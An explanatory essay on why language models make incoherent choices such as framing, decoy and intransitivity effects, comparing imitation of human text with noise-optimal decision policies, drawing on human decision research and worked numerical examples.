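# Why language models choose incoherently: imitation of human biases or optimal response to internal noise

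## Incoherent choice and the two explanations for it in language models

The standard example of incoherent choice is a question about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first program was chosen by 72 percent of the students. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first program.

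If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so both groups faced the same two programs. No student strictly contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. But if the two groups were alike to begin with, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They attributed it to people's habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People tend to play safe with gains and gamble with losses, and the wording determines which they think they are facing.

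Language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, also change their choices when the wording changes. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports this across 11 families of models. One explanation is that the models learned this behavior from people's writing. Another is that it is a good strategy for any system with noisy internal processing, whether a brain or a computer.

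### What coherence requires

Choices or probability judgments are incoherent when no single set of preferences or beliefs could produce them. Bad preferences can still be coherent. For example, someone who wanted as many deaths as possible could answer the epidemic question coherently, as long as he gave the same answer to both versions.

The formal standard is expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a number called its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and ranks options by the sum. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) sets out four substantive assumptions behind the theory and orders them by how hard they are to give up. The hardest is invariance, which says that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. Nobody disputes it, but people's answers to the epidemic question violate it. Next is dominance,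 which says that an option should be chosen if it is better in some state of the world and at least as good in every other. Transitivity says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The last is cancellation, which says that a state of the world should not affect the choice if it yields the same result whichever option is chosen. Many theorists reject it.

People even violate dominance, choosing an option that is worse whatever happens, when they cannot see that it is worse. In another problem from the 1981 paper, 150 respondents made two choices side by side. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, chosen by 73 percent, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of winning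 $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite combination, chosen by 3 percent, gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it is always $10 better. When the experimenters showed a different group the combined amounts, all 86 people chose the better option. Each respondent in the original problem made both choices, so the results show incoherence within individuals, not just between groups.

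Transitivity is more closely tied to having preferences at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), utilities can represent an agent's preferences over a finite set of options exactly when those preferences are transitive and complete (complete means that the agent can compare any two options). An agent who chooses in a circle has no such utilities, and can also lose money through a scheme called a money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) describes. Suppose someone holds A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She willingly trades A for C, then C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A, which leaves her with A again but less money.

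Not every philosopher is persuaded that circular preferences are irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a buyer who compares three cars in pairs, judging one pair by speed, another by safety and the third by looks, because those features stand out in each pair. Each comparison seems sensible, but the resulting preferences can be circular. The philosopher John Broome replies that how desirable a fully described car is should not depend on which car it is compared with.

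Beliefs also have to obey the laws of probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the other group the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch are the odds before reading it times a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. Both groups read the same sketches, so that factor cancels and the first group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the second group's, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers.

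A choice anomaly is a systematic form of incoherence, and a handful recur in the work on language models. A framing effect occurs when a choice changes because the same outcomes are described differently. Anchoring occurs when a previously mentioned number pulls a later estimate towards it, even when the number is plainly irrelevant. In a well-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then guessed what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45 percent, and those who saw it stop at 10 guessed 25 percent.

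A decoy effect occurs when adding an option that hardly anyone wants changes the choice between the other two. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) discusses an experiment with two gambles worth about the same, an 83 percent chance of $12 and a 67 percent chance of $15. Adding a 78 percent chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and payoff, draws people toward the first. If the added gamble is instead a 62 percent chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both respects, people shift toward the second. About a fifth of choices reversed in this way. Intransitive choice, finally, means choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is the cycle that the money pump exploits.

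### Random scatter and systematic bias

People sometimes give different answers to the same question, and this variation alone can look like incoherence. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate this in *Transitivity of Preferences* with a professor who meets her student three times a week. She chooses the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearest place, so her ranking is transitive on any given day, but combining the three days' rankings produces a cycle.

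There is a way to tell such a mixture from real intransitivity. If a chooser holds some transitive ranking at every moment, though not always the same one, then for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The professor's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just passes. A colleague of hers picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time. His sum is 1.1, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce, even though he looks more consistent than she does. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to many existing sets of human and animal choices, including some from studies designed to provoke cycles, they found violations about as often as chance alone would produce. The evidence that people have truly intransitive preferences is therefore weaker than is commonly believed, and anyone who looks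 for cycles in a language model faces the same difficulty.

Random errors cancel out when a question is asked often enough, but a systematic bias remains, as the 50-point gap in the epidemic problem does. Tversky and Kahneman called such departures from the theory "too systematic to be dismissed as random error". Noise may still cause them, because the best response to random noise can itself be systematic. For example, a shopper who can't quite read a price tag does well to guess something near the usual price. The blur moves her reading up or down at random, but adjusting toward the usual price lowers her guess every time she sees a high tag. The noise-optimality explanation relies on this link between random noise and systematic bias.

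### How a language model is made and asked to choose

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set in stages, starting with pretraining. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. Nothing at this stage rewards good decisions. If a text shows somebody choosing the certain rescue, the model scores well by predicting that choice. The resulting model, called the pretrained backbone, can continue almost any text but has not been specifically trained to answer questions.

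Developers then usually fine-tune the backbone, training it to predict the answers in a smaller collection of questions with the kind of answers they want. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human ratings, often through a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a math problem is right or a piece of code passes its tests. The score is something like a payoff for the model, and its source matters because human raters can share the bias in the answers they rate, while a test of whether code works can't.

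Training also involves randomness, because random seeds set the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs of the same training procedure can produce somewhat different models. This randomness ends before anyone asks the model a question.

To answer, the finished model works one token at a time. It gives each candidate token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token:

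p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

*T* is the temperature, which the person running the model can usually set. Suppose the only candidates are "A" and "B", and A's score is higher by 1. The model answers A about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88 percent at 0.5, and more than 99.99 percent at 0.1, the setting that Wang and Zhang used. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the model chooses the candidate with the highest score approaches 100 percent.

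The experimenter therefore controls some of the scatter in a model's answers by setting the sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature does not make the model coherent. A model can answer A every time to one wording of a problem and B every time to another, because the wording changes the scores it gives to the answers. The noise-optimality explanation depends on whether anything inside the model before sampling counts as noise, which is a harder question.

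### The two explanations

According to the imitation explanation, a model shows an anomaly because it learned to reproduce human text that contains or describes it. The text might be a forum thread where people explain why they took the safe offer, or a psychology textbook that prints the epidemic problem along with the percentages. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, give the usual short version, which is that models train mainly on what people wrote, learn to replicate its patterns, and so tend to reflect human-like biases. Wang and Zhang likewise suggest that learning from human text can embed decision tendencies without any explicit reward. Both papers offer this as background, and their experiments measure how often anomalies occur, not where they come from. If imitation is the full explanation, the anomaly helps the model only by making its predictions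 of human text more accurate.

According to the noise-optimality explanation, an anomaly results from the policy that earns the most given the system's internal noise, meaning random loss or corruption of information between its input and its choice. The idea comes from research on people. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, found that people who weigh evidence over time discard some of the information about whichever alternative is currently doing worse. This can make their choices circular. It also protects them against late noise, which enters after they have combined the evidence but before they choose, and participants with more late noise relied on the policy more. One reservation is that the cycles in their data violate a majority rule that the professor with three classrooms would violate too. Howes and colleagues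 make a similar argument about decoys. If a chooser can only roughly estimate the options' values and roughly judge which option is better on each feature, the decoy provides useful information, and a chooser who ignored it would earn less on average.

The internal-noise explanation applies to language models only if two conditions hold, and the human experiments cannot establish either. The model must lose information at random while computing its answer, and its training must have rewarded choices that lead to good outcomes, or at least favored a policy suited to that loss of information.

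The two explanations do not exclude each other. Imitation might account for a model's framing effects and noise for its decoy effects. They can also combine. Perhaps people show framing and anchoring effects because these are optimal responses to the noise in human brains, and models show them because they copy people. A model's policy would then be fitted to human noise rather than its own, and imitation would be the right explanation for the model. For some anomalies, both explanations may be false. A model might favor the option labeled A only because the right answer happened to be there in its fine-tuning examples. Noise might also produce an anomaly directly, without any optimal response to it. The abstract of a 2026 talk, *Noise and Bias*, refers to recent work suggesting that familiar anomalies in human choice may be due simply to regularities in the noise.

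Which explanation is correct affects whether we should expect more capable systems to be more coherent. One argument for expecting this is that incoherence leaves an agent worse off. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent should have transitive preferences because circular ones have bad effects. A reader objected that the theorem linking preferences to expected utility requires an agent to satisfy four axioms, and that the essay had argued for only two. Gustafsson holds that money-pump arguments can defend all four. But showing that incoherence harms an agent doesn't show that it does more harm than the alternative. If an anomaly is the best response to noise, it should disappear as the system's noise falls, and forcing the system to be coherent before then would make its choices worse. If the anomaly is copied from people, there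 is no reason to expect a better predictor of human text to be more coherent than the people who wrote it, and much depends on what the later stages of training reward.

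## How internal noise can make incoherent choice optimal

Standard economic theory implies that a person will pick the option with the highest expected utility every time, as Woodford (2022) notes in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*. A common fix is to add a random error to each option's utility and assume that the person picks the option with the highest total. This makes choices vary, but it can't explain the decoy effect, in which people choose an option more often when a decoy appears beside it. The biologists Lea and Ryan reported irrational mate choice of this kind in túngara frogs. Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, explains why adding random errors can't produce the effect. When the only options are A and B, a person picks A if its total is higher than B's. When a third option C is available, A's total has to be higher than both B's and C's.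 So if people pick A over B 45 percent of the time, they will pick A at most 45 percent of the time once C is there, however bad C is.

Noise can still cause such an effect indirectly if the chooser corrects for it, as the shopper with the blurred price tag does. Such corrections can depend on the problem's wording or on the other options.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

How far the shopper should adjust depends on how noisy her reading is. Suppose a buyer looks over a secondhand bicycle and gets the impression that it is worth $60. Her impressions are right on average but scatter around the true value with variance s². She also knows that bicycles in this shop are worth *m* on average and vary around that figure with variance t². She can combine the two by starting at the shop's average and moving some fraction *k* of the way toward her reading *r*:

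estimate = m + k(r − m)

If *k* is too small, she ignores real differences between bicycles. If it is too large, she mistakes her own random errors for real differences. Her expected squared error is (1 − k)²t² + k²s², which is lowest at

k = t² / (t² + s²)

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. When the values and the errors both follow bell curves, no other estimate has a smaller expected squared error.

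Say the shop's average is $40 and both standard deviations are $10. Then *k* is 100/200, or 0.5, and the buyer should estimate $50, halfway between the average and her impression. Her typical error falls from $10 to about $7. If her impressions had a standard deviation of only $1, *k* would be 100/101, or about 0.99, and she should estimate $59.80, almost the same as her impression.

If the same bicycle were in a more expensive shop, where the average is $80, her impression would still be $60, but her best estimate would be $70. Suppose that, for the same price, she could instead have a bicycle she knows is worth $55. She should take it in the cheap shop, but in the expensive shop she should take the one that looks like $60. To an observer, her preference would seem to have reversed. With the smaller noise, her estimates would be $59.80 and $60.20, so she would make the same choice in both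 shops.

A description can change expectations in the same way. A surgeon who quotes a 90 percent survival rate rather than a 10 percent death rate may be hinting that the operation compares well with others, so a patient could reasonably think better of it. *A Bayesian model of context-sensitive value attribution* goes further by making the incentive value of any option depend on its context. Whether choices that vary with context are incoherent depends on what the context reveals. The buyer holds a single set of beliefs about bicycles and shops throughout, and her choices are a mistake only if the shop has nothing to do with what its bicycles are worth.

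Shrinkage produces incoherence only when the prior or the noise changes between one presentation of an option and another. If all the options share the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage moves every estimate toward the same point by the same fraction and leaves their order unchanged. If the prior and noise differ between options but stay fixed for each one, every option still has one typical estimate, so preferences based on those estimates can't form a cycle.

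Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, deliberately varied the noise in an experiment where 300 participants repeatedly chose between taking one amount of money for themselves and giving another amount to someone else. One group saw the amounts as ordinary numbers. The other had to work out each amount from a sum, which made the amounts harder to judge without changing them. As shrinkage predicts, the second group responded less to changes in the amounts. They also chose to give significantly more often.

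That second result probably isn't generosity, although it looks like it. In another part of the experiment, participants saw the same numbers again and only had to judge which was larger. The group with the sums was again less sensitive to the numbers, and less often picked the one that had earlier been their own payment. The best explanation Witzig found is that people expected this number to be the smaller of the two, and relied on that expectation more when the numbers were hard to read. But he had to infer the expectation from the choices, and he cites the economist Benjamin Enke's warning that it is often unclear what prior such a model should assume. This is a serious problem because a researcher who can pick the prior afterwards can explain a shift in either direction.

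The Bayesian Sampler, a model of how people judge probabilities, applies a similar correction to small samples of imagined cases.

### Risk aversion and anchoring

Witzig's model builds on one by the economists Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), who used shrinkage to explain why people avoid risk. The person in their model wants as much money as possible on average, but has only a noisy sense of how large each amount is. The noise grows in proportion to the amount, so telling $10 from $12 is as hard as telling $100 from $120. Witzig cites independent evidence from psychology that people's ability to tell two written numbers apart depends strongly on the ratio between them.

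The best response is to shrink the logarithm of each amount. A true ratio of X to C then typically looks like (X/C)^k, where *k* is the weight from the formula above. Faced with a choice between C for certain and a probability *p* of winning X, the person will typically gamble only if

p × (X/C)^k > 1

With perfect perception, *k* is 1, and a coin flip for anything over $20 is better than a certain $10. If *k* is 0.8, the prize has to be more than about $23.80. Someone who requires this larger prize is only allowing for the chance that a large number looks larger than it is, even though they seem to dislike risk.

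The same arithmetic reproduces the reversal in the epidemic problem. With *k* at 0.8, the ratio of 600 lives saved to 200 shrinks from 3 to about 2.4, so the one-in-three gamble seems to save only about 0.8 times as many people, on average, as the certain option. In the version about deaths, the ratio of 600 to 400 shrinks from 1.5 to about 1.38, so the gamble, now a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, seems to cause about 0.92 times as many deaths, on average, as the certain option, and it becomes the better choice. Because individual readings vary, most choices, but not all, would favor the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

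This result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that readers understand the probabilities exactly but have only a rough sense of numbers as simple as 200 and 600, and that they never subtract the deaths from 600.

Anchoring has a related explanation, in which the limit is the time that thinking takes. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of limited resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who starts from the anchor and adjusts her estimate step by step. Each step takes time, so she should stop when the accuracy another step is likely to add is no longer worth the time.

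For example, suppose the anchor is 40 points away from the answer she would reach with unlimited time, and each step halves the remaining gap, to 20, 10, 5 and then 2.5. If she would accept up to 6 more points of error to save a step, she should stop after two steps, still 10 points off toward the anchor, because a third step would remove only 5. If she would accept only 2, she should take four steps and end up 2.5 points off. Anchoring should therefore weaken when accuracy matters more and strengthen when time is more valuable.

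Shrinkage can explain anchoring when the anchor carries information, as a seller's asking price does. It explains the wheel-of-fortune result less well, since a random number shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the United Nations. The stepwise account explains that result better because it only requires the anchor to be a starting point. But it also has to explain why people start from a number they know is irrelevant, and the only reason may be that the experimenter asked about it.

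### Discarding the weaker evidence

Intransitive choice needs a different mechanism, because preferences can form a cycle only if an option's value depends on what it is compared with. Tsetsos and colleagues studied a policy with this property, which they call selective integration. The chooser compares two options one feature at a time and keeps a running total for each option, adding the better score in full but only part of the worse one.

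Take three options with scores on three features: A = (3, 2, 1), B = (1, 3, 2) and C = (2, 1, 3). Each adds up to 6, so a chooser who simply added the scores would be indifferent. With a discount of 0.5, the lower score on each feature counts for half:

| Comparison | Loser's total | Winner's total |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A: 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 | B: 0.5 + 3 + 2 = 5.5 |
| B against C | B: 0.5 + 3 + 1 = 4.5 | C: 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5 |
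| C against A | C: 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5 | A: 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. In each pair, the winner is ahead by a small margin on two of the three features, and the loser is ahead by a large margin on the third. The discount penalizes whichever option is behind on more features.

Discarding evidence can improve choices when late noise makes the totals unreliable, but not without that noise. Suppose one option has scores (5, 5) and another has (4, 4). Plain addition gives totals of 10 and 8, a gap of 2. With the discount, the totals are 10 and 4, a gap of 6. If independent late noise with a standard deviation of 4 is added to each total, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of 4√2, or about 5.7. The first option then still has the higher total about 64 percent of the time with plain addition and about 86 percent of the time with the discount.

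The policy also causes some mistakes. For example, (5, 4, 4) is better than (2, 5, 5), with 13 points against 12, but after the discount it scores only 9 against 11. The policy helps overall only if such pairs are rare enough, and late noise is strong enough, for the wider gaps to make up for these mistakes.

Tsetsos and colleagues checked this with simulations in which each option produced twelve values, averaging 100 for the better option and 95 for the worse, with a standard deviation of 10. The best discount was zero without late noise and rose as late noise increased. A calculation from these settings shows that, without late noise, plain addition picks the better option about 89 percent of the time, and a discount of 0.5 lowers this to about 86 percent. With late noise of standard deviation 15 at every step, accuracy is about 75 percent for plain addition and about 84 percent with the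 discount.

Noise that blurs the scores before the chooser compares them has the opposite effect. The option that seems ahead on a feature may not be, so discounting the other option's score does more harm, and the best discount falls back toward zero. Whether a noisier chooser should be more intransitive therefore depends on where the noise enters.

Tripling every score is a simpler way to widen the gap. The options (5, 5) and (4, 4) become (15, 15) and (12, 12), so the gap is again 6 and the accuracy under the same late noise is again 86 percent. This adds no distortion, so A, B and C would still tie with each other. Tsetsos and colleagues concede that a strong enough equal boost to both options could do better than selective integration, but they assume that brains can't provide one because stronger signals use more energy. Selective integration widens the gap by weakening signals, so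 it uses less energy than plain addition.

Glimcher (2022) also describes inconsistent choice as an optimal trade-off between how precisely the brain represents values and the bodily resources that precision requires. The argument for intransitive choice therefore depends on a limit on signal strength as well as on late noise, because a system that could amplify its signals freely would not benefit from the distortion.

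Even a limit on signal strength may not be enough to make incoherent choice optimal. If a chooser knows that scores usually lie between 4 and 5, it can subtract 3.5 from each one and then triple the result. The options become (4.5, 4.5) and (1.5, 1.5). The gap is 6 again, and no signal is stronger than the original 5. Tsetsos and colleagues looked only for the best discount, not for the best policy of any kind, so their simulations don't rule this out. But subtracting a baseline works only while the scores stay in a narrow range. If the range changes, the chooser needs a new baseline, and the same score will then produce a different signal in a different context, so incoherence could return in another form. *Do humans make good decisions?* (Summerfield and Tsetsos, 2014) discusses the view that people's inconsistent choices may come from efficient coding of this general sort, which amplifies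 expected inputs more than unexpected ones.

### Do people choose this way?

The human evidence for selective integration comes mainly from four experiments by Tsetsos and colleagues with 93 participants. In the first, 28 people watched two side-by-side streams of nine bars, with a new pair every 0.4 seconds. They then judged which stream had the taller bars on average, and a £15 bonus depended on how well they did. Some trials, mixed in with the ordinary ones, compared two of three streams, A, B and C, that had the same average height. A was taller than B in six of the nine pairs, B was taller than C in six, and C was taller than A in six. Participants chose the stream that was taller more often 61, 63 and 62 percent of the time in the three comparisons.

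Haste doesn't seem to explain the preference for frequent winners. The preference was similar when the experimenters slowed the bars to one pair per second for another 17 people. In a third experiment, with 27 people, it was stronger with twelve pairs than with six, so more information didn't reduce it either.

Participants did better when the taller stream was the more variable one. Selective integration explains this, but counting how often each stream won does not, although it would also lead to a preference for frequent winners. For example, streams with scores of (20, 10) and (15, 15) each win once and add up to 30, but with a discount of 0.5 on the lower score in each pair, the variable stream wins by 25 to 22.5.

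The fourth experiment tested for cycles in each individual's choices. The bars now stood for the intelligence, motivation and experience of job candidates, and most of the 21 participants saw each pair from the same three candidates 162 times. Eleven participants had a statistically significant cycle in their majority choices, ten in the predicted direction and one in the opposite direction. The three candidates were equally good, so these cycles did not lead participants to choose worse candidates.

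Majority cycles don't prove that anyone was intransitive at a given moment, as the example of the professor with three classrooms showed. Only three participants failed the stricter test, which a mixture of transitive rankings can't fail. Tsetsos and colleagues reasonably reply that this test misses real cycles when choices are noisy. If someone follows a cycle with the same probability *p* in every pair, the sum in the test is 3p − 1, which exceeds 1 only when *p* is above two-thirds. Someone who followed the cycle in the table above, with late noise of standard deviation 4 on each total, would choose each winner only about 57 percent of the time and so would pass easily.

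But a test that can't detect weak cycles doesn't show that they exist. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model within a Fechnerian and random utility framework*, a 2017 commentary, sharpens this objection by showing how to interpret selective integration within a random utility framework. In that framework, a person's utilities may vary from one occasion to the next but rank the options transitively each time. Tsetsos and colleagues answer that, unlike the professor's timetable, bar heights in a laboratory give people no reason to change their ranking from trial to trial. They also simulated the most obvious alternative cause, people's tendency to give more weight to the latest bars, and found that it would almost never produce a significant cycle.

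The more important finding for the noise-optimality explanation is that people with more late noise discounted more. Tsetsos and colleagues estimated each participant's discount and late noise by fitting their model to that person's choices, and the correlations between the two ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 across the four experiments. To check whether the fitting method had created this link, they applied it to simulated choices in which the two were unrelated, and the correlation was only 0.03. But they didn't vary anyone's late noise, so people with noisier decisions might discount more for some other reason, such as paying less attention. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* is consistent with the original study, reporting an analysis in which the discount adapts to decision noise.

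### What a decoy reveals

Howes and colleagues give a different argument for decoy effects, in which the chooser gains information instead of discarding it. Its simplest version needs no numbers. Suppose someone knows nothing about options A and B except that their values come from the same distribution. B is better with probability 1/2. Then a third option D arrives from the same distribution, and she learns only that B is better than D. Three options can fall in six equally likely orders, and B is ahead of D in three of them:

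- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D

B is ahead of A in two of these three, so the probability that B is better than A has risen to 2/3. She should choose B, even though she has learned nothing new about A and would never choose D. If she had learned instead that both A and B were better than D, the probability would have stayed at 1/2, so a decoy is useful only if it is clearly worse than one option but not the other.

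Real choosers know more than this, and the full model gives them two sources of information: a rough calculation of each gamble's expected value (its probability multiplied by its payoff), and simple comparisons, such as whether one probability is higher than another. It is hard to work out in one's head whether 83 percent of $12 is more than 67 percent of $15, because the results, $9.96 and $10.05, are almost the same, but it is easy to see that an 83 percent chance of $12 is better than a 78 percent chance of $10, since both the probability and the payoff are higher. The best policy is to estimate each gamble's average value across all the sets of gambles in the environment that could have led to the same rough calculations and comparisons, and then choose the gamble with the highest average.

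Howes and colleagues simulated billions of choices. When the calculations were exact, comparisons added nothing and decoys had no effect. As calculation noise increased, decoy effects grew, and a chooser who used both calculation and comparisons earned more than one who relied on calculation alone. Errors in the comparisons made decoys matter less.

They then fitted the model to the gamble experiment, which the psychologist Wedell had run with decoys in several positions. After they adjusted three settings (the calculation noise, the rate of comparison errors and a distortion of probabilities), the model's choice rates differed from people's by an average of 1.2 percentage points. It also correctly produced no effect for a control decoy that paid less than both gambles. In a stricter test, they fitted the model only to how often people switched away from the option next to the decoy. It still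 produced decoy effects in the right conditions, but they were larger than those people showed.

Two other findings fit the idea that decoys help with hard comparisons. Farmer et al. (2016) found that the decoy effect persisted when choices had real consequences, but disappeared when one option had a much higher expected value than the other, so that a rough calculation was enough to choose between them. Pettibone gave people between two and eight seconds to look at the options, and decoys had less effect on those with less time. Howes and colleagues reproduce this by assuming that time pressure causes more errors in comparisons but leaves calculation noise the same. If time pressure made calculations noisier instead, the same model would predict a larger decoy effect. A change in the decoy effect under time pressure is therefore hard to interpret without measuring which kind of noise the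 pressure adds.

The model does less well with phantom decoys, which are attractive options that people can see but can't choose. It predicts that a phantom will make people less likely to choose the option that the phantom beats. One experiment with gambles found this, but Pettibone and Wedell found mostly the reverse with consumer products. Of the 262 people in one of their experiments, 79 consistently moved toward the option that the phantom beat, 27 moved away from it as the model predicts, and the other 156 showed no clear pattern. Howes and colleagues suggest that the 27 were choosing rationally, which leaves the 79 unexplained.

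A more basic difficulty is that experimenters create a decoy by making a slightly worse copy of one option. Beating a copy that was made to be worse doesn't show that an option is good, so a participant who understood the design should ignore the decoy. Howes and colleagues' argument works for a chooser whose habits suit an environment where options turn up independently of each other. It also depends on how payoffs and probabilities are related in that environment. If higher payoffs always came with correspondingly lower probabilities, all gambles would be worth about the same, and comparing them would reveal little. In the simulations, the decoy effect dropped quickly once the correlation between probability and payoff went below −0.9, and it reversed at −1.

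Selective integration also produces decoy effects, but without this benefit. Tsetsos and colleagues give the example of a choice between holidays in Bali, which scores 35 for weather and 15 for expense, and Berlin, which scores 10 and 30. If the chooser ignores the lowest score on each feature, Bali wins by 35 to 30. Adding Dresden, which scores 5 and 25, reverses the choice. Dresden now has the lowest weather score, so Berlin keeps its 10 points, but Bali still has the lowest expense score and loses its 15. Berlin wins by 40 to 35, although Bali's full score is 50 and Berlin's is 40. The decoy leads to a worse choice here, so the policy is worthwhile only if it does well enough on other choices. Both explanations start from noise, but a decoy is helpful evidence in one and a source of occasional mistakes in the other.

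### The conditions for noise optimality

An anomaly is a best response to noise only if the noise is real, of the right kind, and harder to remove than to compensate for. Selective integration helps only when there is late noise and signal strength is limited. The decoy argument depends on calculation being noisy and comparisons being reliable. A system that calculates exactly would gain nothing from selective integration or from being influenced by a decoy. Juechems et al. (2020) explicitly treat late noise as a fixed limit on the precision of the human brain and ask which distortions of value and probability would then earn the most reward. They find that the distortions people show are close to optimal, and that people adapt when an experiment changes which distortion is best.

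Something must also have selected the policy because it earned more under that noise. Evolution or learning from rewards could do this, even if the chooser doesn't know about the noise. A policy that arose for another reason might look the same, but then noise wouldn't explain why the chooser has it. The talk *Noise and Bias* proposes that people mix imprecise attempts to maximize value with simpler shortcuts. If so, some anomalies would come from the shortcuts.

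*Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* reports evidence that people adapt poorly to some of their own noise. In its experiments, people judged the average tilt of a set of striped patches. The researchers made this harder either by fading the patches, which adds noise to each reading, or by making the tilts more varied, which adds noise when people combine the readings. People adjusted well to faded patches. With varied tilts they were overconfident and neglected what they knew about which answer was more common, when they should have relied on it more. This is a problem for selective integration, which is supposed to protect against noise that arises after the initial reading. It doesn't refute the explanation, because evolution could have given people a fixed discount that suits their usual noise. A fixed discount would stay the same when an experimenter adds noise,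 whereas one that people adapt to their current noise would change.

Finally, the prior has to fit the environment. The buyer who trusts a shop's average does well only if the shop's prices reflect what its bicycles are worth. Experimenters often make laboratory problems unusual on purpose, with equally good options or decoys, so a policy can fail there and still be the best one for ordinary life. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the explanation hard to test, since almost any bias would be optimal in some environment. To test it, researchers have to measure or control the environment and work out which policy would earn the most there before they look at the choices.

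## How learning to predict human text reproduces human choice anomalies

Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token. If the text records people's choices, predicting it well includes reproducing their framing effects, and training doesn't penalize the model when those choices are inconsistent with each other.

### Matching the frequencies in the text

The score is a penalty: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and a probability near 0 costs a great deal. The average penalty is called the cross-entropy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as the left side of the equation below, and *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the right side:

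E[−log q(x)] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here *p* is the distribution that the text *x* comes from, and *q* is the model's distribution. H(p), the entropy of the text, measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. D(p‖q) measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model gives every continuation the probability with which it occurs.

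Suppose the text contained a huge number of answers to the epidemic problem, split as Tversky and Kahneman's students split. The certain option gets 72 percent when the outcomes are lives saved and 22 percent when they are deaths. If the model gives the certain option a probability of *q* in the lives-saved version, its average penalty there is

−0.72 ln q − 0.28 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.72. The same calculation for the other version gives 0.22.

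| Probability of the certain option (saved / die) | Penalty, saved | Penalty, die | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% / 22% | 0.593 | 0.527 | 0.560 |
| 47% / 47% | 0.721 | 0.661 | 0.691 |
| 99% / 1% | 1.297 | 1.021 | 1.159 |

The 47 percent row shows the best a model can do if it has to treat both versions alike. Even then, this coherence raises its penalty by almost a quarter, so training pushes the model away from it. Overconfidence raises the penalty even more.

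A model that has matched these frequencies shows the human gap of 50 points only if the software draws answers at a temperature of 1. If the software always picks the more likely answer, the model chooses the certain option every time in one version and never in the other, so the gap becomes 100 points. At a temperature of 0.5, the two rates are about 87 and 7 percent, and at 0.1, Wang and Zhang's setting, the gap is almost 100 points. Always picking the more likely answer can also hide an anomaly. If people chose the certain option 80 percent of the time in one version and 60 percent in the other, a model that matched those rates would choose it every time in both and appear coherent. An effect larger or smaller than the human one is therefore not evidence against imitation.

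Something like this exaggeration occurs in practice. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had language models play the participants in social science experiments and compared 25 effects with the human results. They measured each effect as the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups. The average error relative to the human effects was between 1.25 and 3.90 for three frontier models and 0.80 for an unadapted Qwen model. Ye and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the later stages of training, which make a model's answers more uniform, but they compared different models rather than the same model before and after those stages.

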